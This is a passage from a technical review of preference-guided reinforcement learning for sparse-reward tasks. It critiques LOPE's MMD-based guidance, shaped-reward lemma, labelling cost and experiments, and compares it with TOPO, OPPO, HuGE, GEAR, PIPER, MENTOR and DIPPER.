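Each additional cell on the route lowers the distance by 0.0002, no matter how far the agent is from the end. The narrow kernel therefore rewards progress along the route. It doesn't help an agent find its way back after leaving the route, because all cells off the route count as equally far away.

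The last row shows that an agent cannot reduce its distance by standing at the locked door, whereas it could keep collecting a reward given for every step spent there. However, the agent that waits halfway has a far larger distance than one that never followed the route, even though it has made more progress. This is because the first term of the formula is large whenever an agent spends a long time in one place, and with a narrow kernel it can outweigh the other terms. A wider kernel reduces this problem because nearby cells then count as partly the same.

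The distance also ignores the order in which the agent visits states. In a key-door-treasure task, this matters little if each state records whether the agent is carrying the key. However, *Policy Optimization with Smooth Guidance Learned from State-Only Demonstrations* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares only the agent's coordinates when it uses MMD on such a task, so going to the key and then the door looks the same as going to the door first, provided the agent spends the same time in each place. The full trajectories would still tend to differ, since only an agent that fetched the key first could get through the door and spend time beyond it.

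### One distance for each trajectory

The guidance step is a variant of state marginal matching, in which the agent learns a policy whose overall state distribution is close to a chosen target. Some methods use a uniform target, so the agent visits all states about equally often, while others use the states from a few expert demonstrations. LOPE uses the preferred trajectories as its target, and it measures each trajectory's distance from that target separately instead of pooling all the agent's states.

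Wang and colleagues do this because few recorded steps come from new regions. Suppose the agent plays eight episodes of 240 steps in the grid. It never gets through the door in seven of them, and in the other it spends the last 24 steps beyond the door. Those 24 steps are only 1.25% of the 1,920 recorded, so they have little effect on the pooled distribution.

Suppose further that every preferred trajectory spends half its time beyond the door, and that the kernel equals 1 for two states on the same side of the door and 0 otherwise. Each of the seven failures then has a distance of 0.50 from the preferred trajectories, and the successful episode has a distance of 0.32, so the policy update can favour the actions that led through the door. Pooling all eight episodes gives a single distance of 0.475, compared with 0.500 if the agent had never got through, but doesn't show which episode caused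 the difference.

However, the average of the eight separate distances is 0.478, almost the same as the pooled distance. With squared MMD, the average over trajectories equals the pooled distance, plus a term for how much the agent's episodes differ from one another, plus a constant that depends only on the preferred set. Wang and colleagues' objective therefore gives little extra weight to rare states and slightly discourages variety among the agent's episodes, which is odd for an exploration method.

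The benefit comes from giving each episode its own score, but pooled matching can also produce separate scores. Spending slightly more time in a region changes the pooled distance at a rate of twice the difference between the agent's share of time there and the target share. This rate is 2 × (0.0125 − 0.5), or −0.975, beyond the door and +0.975 in front of it. An algorithm that used these rates as penalties would strongly favour the few steps beyond the door. The 2024 experiments don't compare the two approaches, so they give no direct evidence that measuring distances per trajectory helps.

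Averaging over the preferred set causes another problem when the set contains different routes. Suppose half the preferred trajectories go around a wall on the left and half on the right, and the kernel only distinguishes left from right. A trajectory that keeps to one side has an average distance of 1 from the set. One that spends half its time on each side has an average distance of 0.5, so LOPE pulls the policy toward it, even if it never gets past the wall.

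TOPO, a related method by three of LOPE's authors, avoids this by using the distance to the nearest stored trajectory instead of the average (*Trajectory-Oriented Policy Optimization with Sparse Rewards*). In the same example, keeping to one side then gives a distance of 0, and switching between sides gives 0.5.

### A gap in the shaped reward

Policy-gradient algorithms work with a reward for each step, whereas d applies to a whole trajectory. Lemma 1 in the 2024 version of LOPE is meant to connect the two. It defines a shaped reward

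$$r_g(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\big[\mathrm{dist}(\tau, \mathcal{P})\big], \qquad \mathcal{P}_{s,a} = \{\tau \in \mathcal{P} : (s,a) \in \tau\}$$

where dist(τ, 𝒫) is the average distance from τ to the preferred trajectories. The guidance step then minimises r_g along the agent's path, so the "reward" is really a cost.

As printed, this definition doesn't work for an agent that explores. The set 𝒫_{s,a} contains only preferred trajectories, so if none of them takes action a in state s, the set is empty and r_g is undefined. This will often happen in a region the agent has just discovered. Even where r_g is defined, it measures how far the preferred trajectories are from one another, which is unrelated to how close the agent is to them.

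The proof doesn't resolve this. It rewrites an average over the agent's trajectories as an average over states and actions, but the new average still contains a trajectory τ, and nothing specifies which one.

TOPO has a version of the same lemma that suggests a simple correction. It averages over the trajectories in the agent's current batch ℬ that contain the state and action:

$$r_g(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \in \mathcal{B}_{s,a}}\big[\mathrm{dist}(\tau, \mathcal{P})\big], \qquad \mathcal{B}_{s,a} = \{\tau \in \mathcal{B} : (s,a) \in \tau\}$$

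This cost is always defined because every step the agent has just taken belongs to at least one trajectory in the batch. Converting distances to costs is also valid if all episodes have the same length and each trajectory is weighted by how often it visits the state and action, with the same discounting throughout. The lemma can therefore be repaired, but it is unclear from the paper which definition the experiments used.

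With the corrected definition, the eight episodes in the grid give the following costs:

- An action that the agent took in all eight episodes, such as its first move from the start, costs about 0.48.
- An action that it took only in the successful episode costs 0.32.
- An action that it took only in failed episodes costs 0.50.

Going through the door is among the least penalized actions, as it should be. But every other action that occurred only in the successful episode is penalized just as lightly, including any detour into a dead end. Separating the useful actions from the others takes further episodes, so LOPE still has the credit-assignment problem that affects reward models.

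POSG, the method in the paper on state-only demonstrations, takes a similar approach. Among the agent's current trajectories that pass through a given state, it gives more weight to those closer to a demonstration. The weight is proportional to exp(−κd), where κ is a constant and d is the distance to the nearest demonstration. If κ were 5, the successful episode in the example would count about 2.5 times as much as a failed one. POSG also considers the trajectories' returns.

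Summing the penalties over an episode also favors shorter episodes, because they accumulate fewer penalties. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.5 per step adds up to about 46 over 240 steps but only 32 over 100. This is useful in the grid, where the agent can end an episode early only by reaching the treasure. In a task where the episode ends when a robot falls over, the same penalties would encourage the robot to fall. TOPO weakens this incentive by penalizing only the part of the distance above a threshold, so a trajectory close enough to a demonstration receives no penalty.

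### How many comparisons the ranking needs

Ranking the trajectories takes a lot of comparisons. In each iteration, the annotator compares every new trajectory with all eight in the preferred set, so an agent that plays N episodes needs 8N comparisons before its next update. The following table shows the number of comparisons for the settings of Wang and colleagues. The last column shows how many would be enough if the annotator inserted each new trajectory into a ranked list.

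| Task | Episodes per iteration | Comparisons with all eight | Comparisons with a ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with key, door and treasure | 8 | 64 | at most 32 |
| Two running and hopping robots | 20 | 160 | at most 80 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 30 | 240 | at most 120 |

PEBBLE learned its walking and running tasks with 1,400 comparisons. LOPE would use that many in 6 iterations on the maze or about 22 on the grid. Its comparisons also cover whole episodes, which take longer to watch than one-second clips. Wang and colleagues reduce the labeling work by ranking fewer trajectories as training goes on, but the reduction depends on the task and the agent's progress.

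Most of the comparisons are unnecessary if the annotator is consistent. A new trajectory has only nine possible places among eight ranked ones, so four comparisons are enough to place it. The annotator first compares it with the lowest-ranked trajectory. If it loses, it is discarded. If it wins, a binary search places it among the other seven in three more comparisons. With 20 episodes, of which 15 lose their first comparison, the annotator makes 35 comparisons instead of 160.

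Inserting trajectories one at a time also settles the order among the new ones, which comparing each new trajectory only with the old set doesn't always do. For example, if ten of the 30 new trajectories in the maze beat all eight old ones, the annotator still has to decide which two of the ten to leave out.

The saving depends on transitivity, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. With fewer comparisons, each answer also matters more, because one wrong answer in the first comparison discards a good trajectory. Comparing that trajectory with all eight would give the annotator seven more chances to show that it belongs in the set. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat only the comparisons that decide whether a trajectory is kept.

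Other preference-based methods have used transitivity to get more information from each label. *FLIP* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SeqRank, which uses transitivity to expand a set of comparisons, but notes that SeqRank doesn't relate trajectories from different rounds of labelling. LOPE does relate them, because the preferred set carries over from one iteration to the next and every new trajectory is compared with it.

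### Returns or demonstrations instead of rankings

Self-imitation learning also trains an agent to repeat its own best attempts, but it selects them by return. The agent imitates a past action only if the return that followed was higher than it had predicted. This requires no annotator, but in the grid the agent has nothing to imitate until it first reaches the treasure. Even before then, LOPE's annotator can select an episode in which the agent picked up the key and got no further.

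TOPO starts from demonstrations that reach the sparse reward, perhaps imperfectly, and replaces the one with the lowest return whenever the agent does better. Its stored set therefore improves over time, as LOPE's does. With these demonstrations, the agent doesn't have to find the reward for the first time on its own, but someone has to provide them, and later changes to the set depend on differences in return.

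LOGO also depends on demonstrations that exist before training. LOPE's preferred set comes from the agent itself, so the method can be used when nobody can demonstrate the task. For example, an annotator may well recognise a good gait in a four-legged robot without being able to control its joints. However, the preferred set can never be better than the agent's best episode so far, whereas even one imperfect demonstration may show the whole route to the goal.

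### Preferences over a fixed dataset

Wang and colleagues cite OPPO, an offline method, for avoiding the same "information bottleneck" as LOPE. In *Beyond Reward*, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) start with a fixed set of trajectories and human preferences between pairs of them. They view the trajectories as information about how the environment works and the preferences as information about what the task is.

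OPPO learns from trajectories and the preferences between them at the same time, without a separate reward function. It represents task information as a vector, called a context, and trains the policy together with a model of the preferences. *Beyond Reward* explains that this vector can hold more information about the task than a single reward value. Training the policy and preference model together is meant to prevent the policy from exploiting errors in a badly fitted reward function.

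This addresses the bottleneck more directly than LOPE does, because the policy receives a vector rather than one cost per step. But OPPO has to learn a representation of the preferences, while LOPE can compute its distances from the recordings without any extra training. OPPO also doesn't collect new data, so if no trajectory in the dataset gets through the door, the agent cannot learn what is beyond it, even with a better representation of the preferences.

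Qiu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset*, address sparse rewards in the same offline setting. Value estimates tend to be too optimistic about states and actions that are rare in the data, so their method trains the policy on contrasts instead of estimating values. Successful demonstrations are preferred over both failures from the dataset and artificial behaviour unlike anything in it. They report that the method learned faster and reached substantially better final results than existing methods on difficult sparse-reward benchmarks.

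Unlike LOPE, this method learns from failures, so it can discourage an agent from repeating a common mistake. However, it needs successful trajectories from the start, and it trains the agent to prefer demonstrated actions to untried ones. This is a sensible precaution offline, where the agent cannot check whether an untried action is good, but it discourages exploration. An agent that still has to find the key would learn to avoid actions that might lead to it.

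## Experiments with LOPE on sparse-reward tasks

Wang and colleagues tested LOPE on the grid and on three tasks with simulated robots. Two of the robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, move along a straight channel. The third, the four-legged Ant, must learn to walk and then find its way through an E-shaped maze. In every task, the agent received the environment's sparse reward as well as the preferences.

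| Task | What earns a reward | Longest episode (steps) | Places used to rank trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Reaching the treasure (200 points) | 240 | Key, door, entrance to the treasure room |
| SparseHalfCheetah | Moving past a set distance from the start | 500 | Three points along a 90-unit channel |
| SparseHopper | Moving past a set distance from the start | 500 | Three points along a 10-unit channel |
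| Ant maze | Reaching the goal | 750 | Two corners and the goal |

The rewards for the two channel tasks are not entirely clear. Wang and colleagues write that the robots earn nothing until they reach the set distance, but when discussing the results they mention a "survival bonus" in both tasks. If the robots earned something just for staying upright, the rewards would be less sparse than the description suggests.

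The robot tasks are also long for a discount factor of 0.99. A reward at step 240 adds about 9% of its value to the discounted return from the start of the episode, but a reward at step 500 adds only 0.7%, and one at step 750 adds 0.05%. If the ant reaches the goal near the end of an episode, the sparse reward gives its first steps almost no credit, so the preferences have to provide most of the guidance for those steps.

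These experiments come from the 2024 version of the paper. The November 2025 revision has 15 figures, up from eight. In its abstract, Wang and colleagues again claim that LOPE converges faster and performs better than several leading methods, but they don't name the tasks or baselines or mention a study with human participants.

### Ranking by preset places

Before training, Wang and colleagues chose the places in the table, which they call nodes. In the grid, a trajectory counts as preferred if the agent picks up the key, opens the door or goes through the entrance to the treasure room. Trajectories that end closer to the goal after fewer steps rank higher. In the ant maze, trajectories that pass a farther node get higher priority.

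For the robots, trajectories also rank higher if they pass the nodes "gracefully" and "faster". A graceful robot covers more distance per step at a lower control cost, a penalty for motor effort. A fast one approaches the target in fewer steps. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they weighed grace against speed when the two conflicted.

The 2024 paper describes the rankings as human feedback but reports no study with human participants, and a program could apply most of these rules directly. A person watching a recording could easily see the ant turn a corner, but control cost is much harder to see, and few people could consistently rank 30 ant trajectories by it.

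The nodes also contain more information than the goal alone. Ranking trajectories by straight-line distance to the treasure could lead the agent to wait at the locked door, as in the earlier example, but listing the key as a node prevents this. In the ant maze, heading straight for the goal would fail, and the two corners mark the way around the walls. The experiments therefore test LOPE with an annotator who already knows the route and always recognises partial success, which is the most favourable case in the earlier calculation with three milestones.

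### Results on the four tasks

Wang and colleagues compared LOPE with six other methods:

- PPO on its own.
- NoisyNet, which adds noise to the network's weights.
- PPO+EXP, which adds a count-based bonus to PPO.
- SIL, or self-imitation learning.
- GASIL, a version of SIL that trains a discriminator to tell the agent's best past trajectories from its current ones, and rewards the agent for resembling the best ones.
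- PEBBLE, the only one of the six that learns from preferences.

The learning curves show the average of ten runs per method, with standard errors. "Faster convergence" here means that LOPE's curve rises sooner, not that it has a proved rate of learning.

In the grid, LOPE learned fastest and reached a higher success rate than the other methods. PPO and SIL went a long time without learning to fetch the key and open the door. PPO+EXP learned faster than either and found the treasure, so the grid can be solved without preferences, and LOPE's advantage there is speed. This is plausible because the grid is small enough for a count-based bonus to cover. It has 936 cells, or about 2,800 states if each cell counts separately before the agent has the key, while it has the key, and after the door opens.

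Wang and colleagues also plotted the trained agent's paths beside the preferred trajectories, and the two match closely. This is weak evidence that LOPE uses preferences well, because by the end of training the preferred trajectories are the agent's own best episodes.

On SparseHalfCheetah and SparseHopper, LOPE quickly learned to repeat the behaviour that passed the nodes. PEBBLE and GASIL found the best policy more slowly and sometimes not at all, and PPO did poorly. Wang and colleagues again attribute this to the information bottleneck, because these methods don't use the robot's position directly. But position is a more useful guide in a straight channel, where farther forward is always better, than in a task with detours.

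Wang and colleagues then scored the same agents with the standard dense rewards for HalfCheetah and Hopper, which the agents had not trained on. LOPE's score rose steeply at first and gradually approached that of PPO trained on the dense rewards. They conclude that human feedback can teach near-optimal behaviour. However, the ranking uses nearly the same criteria as the standard rewards, which mainly reward forward speed and penalise control effort. The result shows that LOPE can recover much of the behaviour from rankings of whole trajectories without fitting a reward model, but not that people could supply those rankings.

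The methods differed most in the ant maze. LOPE learned faster and reached a higher success rate than the other methods, while PPO and NoisyNet failed to reach the goal in a reasonable time. SIL never received a reward, so it had no successes to imitate. PEBBLE never received a positive reward either, despite its initial exploration and learned reward model.

### Why PEBBLE's failure is hard to interpret

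PEBBLE's failure is consistent with the argument that comparisons seldom produce deep exploration by themselves, but it could also have several other explanations. Wang and colleagues say that PEBBLE's labels mark one segment as better or the two as equal, but they don't say who or what supplied the labels, how many there were, or what made one segment better. If a program compared short segments by their sparse reward, every early pair in the maze would have been an uninformative tie.

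Walking itself is unlikely to be the cause of PEBBLE's difficulty in the maze, since PEBBLE did well on a four-legged walker when Lee and colleagues gave it a teacher with a dense reward. A teacher that preferred segments closer to the next corner might have helped it similarly in the maze.

PEBBLE also differs from LOPE in ways that have little to do with preferences. Its standard version trains the policy with SAC and uses only the learned reward, whereas LOPE uses PPO-style updates and keeps the environment's reward. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

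The number of labels may have differed as well. LOPE compares each new trajectory with eight stored ones, so a million steps of full-length episodes would take the following number of comparisons if it ranked every trajectory:

| Task | Comparisons per million steps |
|---|---|
| Grid | about 33,300 |
| SparseHalfCheetah and SparseHopper | 16,000 |
| Ant maze | about 10,700 |

LOPE ranks fewer trajectories as training goes on, so the actual number of comparisons would be lower. It could still be far above the budgets researchers usually use to test PEBBLE. These comparisons take almost no effort when a program does the ranking, and the experiments don't show how LOPE would perform if each comparison took a person's time.

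Wang and colleagues call PEBBLE, one of their baselines, the state of the art, but it dates from 2021. They also argue that RUNE's bonus cannot guarantee deep exploration in long tasks. Their experiments don't test that argument because they didn't compare LOPE with RUNE.

Tuning could also account for part of LOPE's lead. The settings that Wang and colleagues list for LOPE vary by task, with initial noise in the robots' actions of 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.17 for the ant and 0.65 for Hopper, for example. These values matter because LOPE relies on random variation to find new states. The other methods might also have benefited from separate tuning on each task.

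### Removing one step at a time

Wang and colleagues ran two reduced versions of LOPE in the grid. The agent never found the treasure without the guidance step. When they removed the reward step instead, it found the treasure but was slow to learn the best policy. They conclude that the preferences help the agent explore and the reward step helps it repeat its successes.

The experiment supports this division of labour in the grid, but LOPE without the guidance step is little more than ordinary PPO. It lacks both the knowledge in the nodes and LOPE's way of using that knowledge. Its failure shows that the two are valuable together, but not how much the MMD distance contributes.

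The version without the reward step is more informative because it shows that the ranking alone was enough to guide the agent to the treasure. The reward step would probably matter less in the ant maze, because discounting reduces a late reward's value far more over 750 steps than over 240.

Varying the number of nodes would show more about what LOPE needs from an annotator. In the earlier calculation, the first treasure came much later when only the open door went unrecognised, and LOPE could be similarly sensitive. Wang and colleagues used three nodes in every task and always kept eight trajectories in the preferred set, so their results don't measure this sensitivity.

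### Wrong labels in the grid

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues mislabelled 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the preferences in the grid. LOPE performed best when no preferences were mislabelled, and they conclude that preference quality significantly affects its performance.

The severity of these error rates depends on what counts as one error. If an error means storing one wrong trajectory, an average of 0.8 of the eight trajectories in the preferred set would be wrong at a 10% error rate, and 2.4 at 30%. The rest would still pull the policy in the right direction.

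If an error instead means reversing a single comparison, the effect depends on how LOPE combines the answers. Suppose a new trajectory is worse than all eight in the preferred set, and each of its comparisons has the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Rule for storing the new trajectory | Chance of a mistake at 10% errors | Chance of a mistake at 30% errors |
|---|---|---|
| It wins at least one comparison | 57% | 94% |
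| It wins at least five of eight | 0.04% | 5.8% |

A 10% error rate would hardly affect LOPE if the rule requires five wins, but would constantly let in bad trajectories if it requires only one. Wang and colleagues don't specify the rule or the kind of error, so their experiment can't show what error rate LOPE tolerates in general.

Independent errors are also easier to correct than consistent ones. Better trajectories will probably replace a poor one that entered the set by chance. But an annotator who always prefers episodes that end beside the locked door would keep putting such trajectories back in the set.

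### Giving the other methods the same nodes

A fairer test would separate the value of knowing the route from the value of LOPE's algorithm. The simplest such test would give PPO a small reward the first time it passes each node in an episode. In the grid, three bonuses of 10 points would add at most 30 points to the return, while the treasure is worth about 73 when the agent reaches it after 100 steps. The bonuses would therefore guide the agent, but reaching the treasure would still earn more than collecting the bonuses alone. A key picked up at step 60 would add about 5.5 points to the return from the start, so PPO would have a reward to learn from long before it first reached the treasure.

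LOPE might still do better in this comparison because it keeps rare successes. If the agent picks up the key in one episode out of 100 and plays eight episodes per iteration, only about one iteration in 13 includes a pickup. PPO would use that episode for one round of updates and then discard it, and later updates could undo what the agent had learned from it. LOPE would keep the episode in its preferred set and steer the agent toward it in every iteration until the agent had produced eight better ones.

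SIL and GASIL also store past episodes, so comparing LOPE with them would be a stricter test if they chose those episodes by nodes instead of by return. GASIL is especially close to LOPE, since both train the agent to resemble its best trajectories. If LOPE still learned faster than GASIL with the same stored episodes, that would be evidence that its distance measure and two-step update help. If the gap disappeared, the choice of episodes would explain most of the original result.

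Testing whether dropping the reward model helps would require giving PEBBLE the same rankings of whole trajectories and the same number of labels as LOPE, along with access to the sparse reward. Building PEBBLE on PPO would also remove the difference in learning algorithms. Wang and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could add these comparisons without rebuilding LOPE.

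## Using comparisons to choose goals and subgoals

LOPE trains the policy to resemble whole preferred trajectories, including their detours. An alternative is to use comparisons only to choose the agent's goals, and other methods to teach it how to reach them.

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach with a method called HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), in which people help only with exploration. The policy is goal-conditioned, meaning it takes a target state as an extra input, so a single network can learn to go to the key, the door or any other place.

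### Going back to a promising state

In the grid with the key, the door and the treasure, HuGE would repeat these steps:

1. The algorithm picks a state that the agent has already reached, called a breadcrumb, and favours states that seem close to the treasure.
2. The agent starts a new episode and heads for the breadcrumb. It stops when it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time.
3. It then takes random actions for a fixed number of steps, which may lead somewhere new.
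4. The algorithm stores the recording and trains the policy on it without using any comparisons.
5. Every so often, people see pairs of reached states and choose the one closer to the goal.
6. The algorithm fits a ranking model, the goal selector, to their answers.

The goal selector estimates the distance f(s, g) from each state s to the goal g. It learns these distances with the Bradley-Terry formula, comparing single states instead of segments.

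The algorithm chooses a state s as the breadcrumb with probability proportional to exp(−αf(s, g)), where α controls how heavily it relies on the goal selector. Suppose the store contains 1,000 states near the start, each with an estimated distance of 3, and one state with the key, whose estimated distance is 1.

| α | Chance that the breadcrumb is the state with the key |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.7% |
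| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 96% |

With a high α, one lucky pickup can redirect nearly all further exploration. The agent also starts exploring as soon as it has the key, instead of first copying whatever it did after an earlier pickup. But a high α also makes mistakes in the ranking more harmful.

### Learning from attempts that missed

HuGE trains the policy by hindsight relabelling. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes the best-known form, hindsight experience replay (HER), which treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at a goal the agent did reach. If the agent sets out for the treasure and ends up in a corner, the trajectory still shows how to get to the corner. HER recomputes the reward for the new goal and passes the relabelled data to a reinforcement learning algorithm.

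HuGE uses a simpler version that needs no reward. It takes an earlier and a later state from the same recording, treats the later one as the intended goal, and trains the policy to repeat the action it took in the earlier one:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{t,\,h>0} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t,\; g = s_{t+h})$$

A 240-step episode provides about 29,000 such examples, even if its return is zero. However, the agent only learns from them how to reach places it has already been. Torne and colleagues found that, in a nine-room maze, an agent trained this way without guided exploration walked into a wall between it and the goal, because its network extrapolated badly from the rooms the agent had visited. An agent that kept returning to rarely visited states did find the goal, but only after exploring every room. With HuGE's guidance, the agent reached the goal much faster.

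### What a wrong comparison does

If annotators mistakenly prefer trajectories in which the agent waits at a locked door, PEBBLE's reward model gives waiting there a high score and the policy learns to wait. In HuGE, the same mistake makes the door a frequent subgoal. The agent wastes exploration there, but the policy still learns a valid route to the door, and that route remains useful after better comparisons correct the ranking.

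Torne and colleagues tested the effect of comparison errors in Four Rooms, a simple navigation task. They added random noise to the distances that a scripted teacher used to compare states. The start was about 1.6 units from the goal. With noise of 1 unit, the goal selector favoured three separate places, only one of which was the goal. The agent explored from all three and still learned to reach the goal, but more slowly. It also learned more slowly, but still succeeded, when comparisons stopped as soon as it entered the second room.

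Errors are more harmful when all annotators make the same one, as when the key lies away from the treasure and every annotator judges by straight-line distance. If the door gets an estimated distance of 1 and the key a distance of 3, then with α at 5 the door is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as the breadcrumb. More labels from the same annotators would only reinforce the error. Torne and colleagues say that policy learning still converges to the optimal solution when feedback is wrong or absent, but the policy cannot learn a route that never appears in its data.

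*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that existing methods for imitating relabelled recordings do not necessarily improve the policy. For example, if an agent has reached the key three times by a long route to the left and once by a short route to the right, plain imitation will favour the left. The comparisons affect which recordings the agent makes, so they can indirectly affect which routes it copies.

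Policies conditioned on very high returns may also favour lucky outcomes over reliable choices, according to evidence cited in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026). The paper attributes such failures to a mismatch between what counts as success in training and in evaluation. It finds that when the two match, imitating successes improves the policy cautiously, and too cautiously where actions have little influence on the outcome.

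### HuGE's experiments

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks with a scripted teacher. Two involve navigation, and one requires a robot arm to push a puck around walls. In the kitchen task, the arm must open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in that order. In the last two, the arm builds structures from three blocks (stacking) or four (Bandu).

The table shows the average final distance to the goal over four runs, where lower is better. Each task has its own scale. "Relabelling only" means the same kind of imitation without guided exploration.

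| Task | HuGE | Relabelling only | 2017 preference method | PPO with a dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pusher | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 11.72 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking | 0.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Bandu | 0.36 | 12.87 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

The PPO column serves as a control that LOPE's experiments lack, because PPO received the same hand-written reward that HuGE's scripted teacher used for its comparisons. In the kitchen and block tasks, this reward specifies the order of the steps, so PPO had the same information about the route as the teacher. PPO did slightly better than HuGE in the maze but made almost no progress with the blocks. Torne and colleagues deliberately kept the reward simple, so a carefully tuned one might have helped. The 2017 method was also trained with PPO, so its poor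 results may partly reflect the learning algorithm.

Learning a ranking also reduced the number of labels needed in Four Rooms. HuGE needed 40% fewer labels than a method that sends the agent to the exact state a person selects when both collected labels every 15 or 100 episodes, and 59% fewer when they collected them every 500. Five comparisons per round worked about as well as 20 or 100, but one was too few.

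For the kitchen task, 109 volunteers in 13 countries provided 2,678 labels, and the agent did better with these than with scripted labels. Torne and colleagues suggest that people may have conveyed more than the simple reward used for the scripted labels. The volunteers were acquaintances of the collaborators, and their instructions listed the three things the robot should open and included a video of a successful attempt. The experiment is good evidence that non-experts can recognise progress on a task once its steps have been explained, but it doesn't test whether they could work out the steps themselves.

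The researchers also trained a real robot arm directly from camera images. The arm used about 130 labels to learn to pick up and place objects, and 150 to learn to draw the letter U. Drawing took about 6 hours of training. Pick-and-place took 20 hours according to the main text, but about 30 according to the appendix. Both experiments began with five imperfect demonstrations.

HuGE turns demonstrations into comparisons by ranking later states above earlier ones. A full 12-step drawing demonstration yields 78 pairs, so five would yield 390, more than twice the number of human labels. The robot tests therefore provide little evidence of how HuGE explores without a demonstrated route.

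### When the agent cannot start over

HuGE begins every attempt from the starting position, but a robot left to train alone has to continue from wherever it is. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), some of whom also worked on HuGE, address this with GEAR in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*. They found that without resets, HuGE often chose targets the agent couldn't reach from its current position, and the agent became trapped.

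GEAR first estimates how often past recordings connect the agent's current state with each possible target. It discards targets below a threshold and uses the comparisons to choose among the rest. If none remain, the agent explores at random. The same policy learns to return to the start, so the agent can practise the task repeatedly.

GEAR learned all four simulated tasks in the study and did significantly better than HuGE. A wheeled robot learned to get around obstacles in a living room with 453 labels from 40 online annotators over 8 hours. A robot arm learned to push a bowl with 200 labels from 22 annotators in about an hour. Both robots started with around ten demonstrations.

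The check could limit exploration in a sparse-reward task. If the agent has picked up the key only once, few recordings lead to that state, and GEAR may discard the target that would help most. Balsells and colleagues caution that frequency in the data is a valid measure of reachability only in a small set of quasistatic systems, where motion is slow enough that momentum matters little.

### One policy that sets subgoals for another

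HuGE gives the agent one intermediate target per attempt, but a long task may need a series of them. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes goal-conditioned hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a high-level policy chooses a goal state and a low-level policy learns to reach it. The high-level policy gets positive feedback when its choice helps complete the task, and the low-level policy gets feedback when it reaches the chosen state.

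With a new subgoal every 15 steps, a 225-step task requires only 15 high-level choices. If the low-level policy can carry them out, each choice produces 15 coordinated steps, which makes deep exploration much easier.

The low-level policy changes during training, so the same high-level choice can lead to different results over time, a problem called non-stationarity. Suppose the high-level policy sends the agent to the key early in training, but the low-level policy steers it into a corner. The stored result makes the key look like a bad subgoal, and the high-level policy may keep learning from that result even after the low-level policy has learned to reach the key.

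Singh, Suttle and colleagues (2024), in *PIPER*, address this by learning a separate reward for the high-level policy. Their method works as follows:

1. It samples pairs of subgoal sequences from past experience.
2. A program prefers the sequence that reached the goal more often, according to the sparse reward.
3. A reward model learns from these labels using the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. The model's scores replace the old rewards in the high-level policy's stored experience.
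5. SAC trains both policies.

PIPER uses no human preferences because Singh and colleagues consider it impractical to collect enough of them. Instead, their program checks where the agent ends up after each subgoal and gives a reward of 0 if it is close to the goal and −1 otherwise. Before the first success, all sequences would tie, so PIPER replaces the final goal with a state that the agent reached in one of the two sequences being compared.

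For example, if two sequences of seven subgoals both miss the treasure, each scores −7. If only the first reached the key, and the key becomes the new goal, the scores are −6 and −7. The first sequence is now preferred, so the reward model learns how to reach the key. This label doesn't indicate that the key is needed for the treasure, whereas a person's comparison in HuGE could.

PIPER gives the high-level policy more consistent rewards, but it can't make stored experience reflect what the low-level policy can do now. That experience records where an older low-level policy took the agent, and the program bases its labels on those outcomes. Singh and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that the learned reward eliminates non-stationarity because it doesn't depend on the changing low-level policy.

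### Keeping subgoals within reach

A useful subgoal must also be achievable. PIPER scores each subgoal g from a state s by

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{sparse}} + \alpha\, V_L(s,g)$$

where V_L is the return that the low-level policy expects when it pursues g, and α is now the weight on feasibility. This is a soft penalty rather than a strict limit. In three of the five test tasks, α is 0.0001. Needing 50 more steps to reach a subgoal then lowers the score by only about 0.005, while reaching the goal after one more subgoal raises it by 1. The term mostly breaks ties in favour of easier subgoals. If α is too large, performance falls, probably because the easiest subgoal of all is to stay put.

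In *MENTOR*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024) have annotators compare subgoals directly. They warn that people may prefer subgoals close to the final goal even when the agent can't reach them yet, so their method penalises subgoals beyond a certain distance from the agent. It raises this limit when the low-level policy succeeds often and lowers it when the policy fails often. The method measures distance in estimated steps, because two places on either side of a wall can be close in a straight line but many steps apart.

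MENTOR learned faster than the other methods on six simulated tasks, five with robot arms and one in Four Rooms. On a pushing task, Zhou and colleagues report that it converged more than three times as fast as HER, although 1,000 episodes took 18.6 minutes with MENTOR and 10.8 with HER. A script supplied most of the labels, so these results provide little evidence about human judgement of subgoals.

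In *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL*, Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) present DIPPER, whose high-level policy learns from comparisons of subgoal sequences using DPO, without a reward model. They argue that methods with a learned reward can still produce infeasible subgoals and become unstable during reinforcement learning.

The objective behind DIPPER also measures feasibility differently. It compares the low-level policy's expected return for a subgoal with the best return any low-level policy could achieve. A distant subgoal therefore carries no penalty once the agent has mastered it, but neither does a subgoal inside a wall, because no policy could reach it. This comparison alone cannot rule out impossible subgoals. The DIPPER paper reports improvements of up to 40% over the best existing methods on navigation and robot-arm tasks.

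### PIPER's results

Singh and colleagues tested PIPER on five simulated tasks with sparse rewards, with five runs per task. In the kitchen task, the robot must open a microwave, and in the hollow-block task, it must lower the block over a fixed post.

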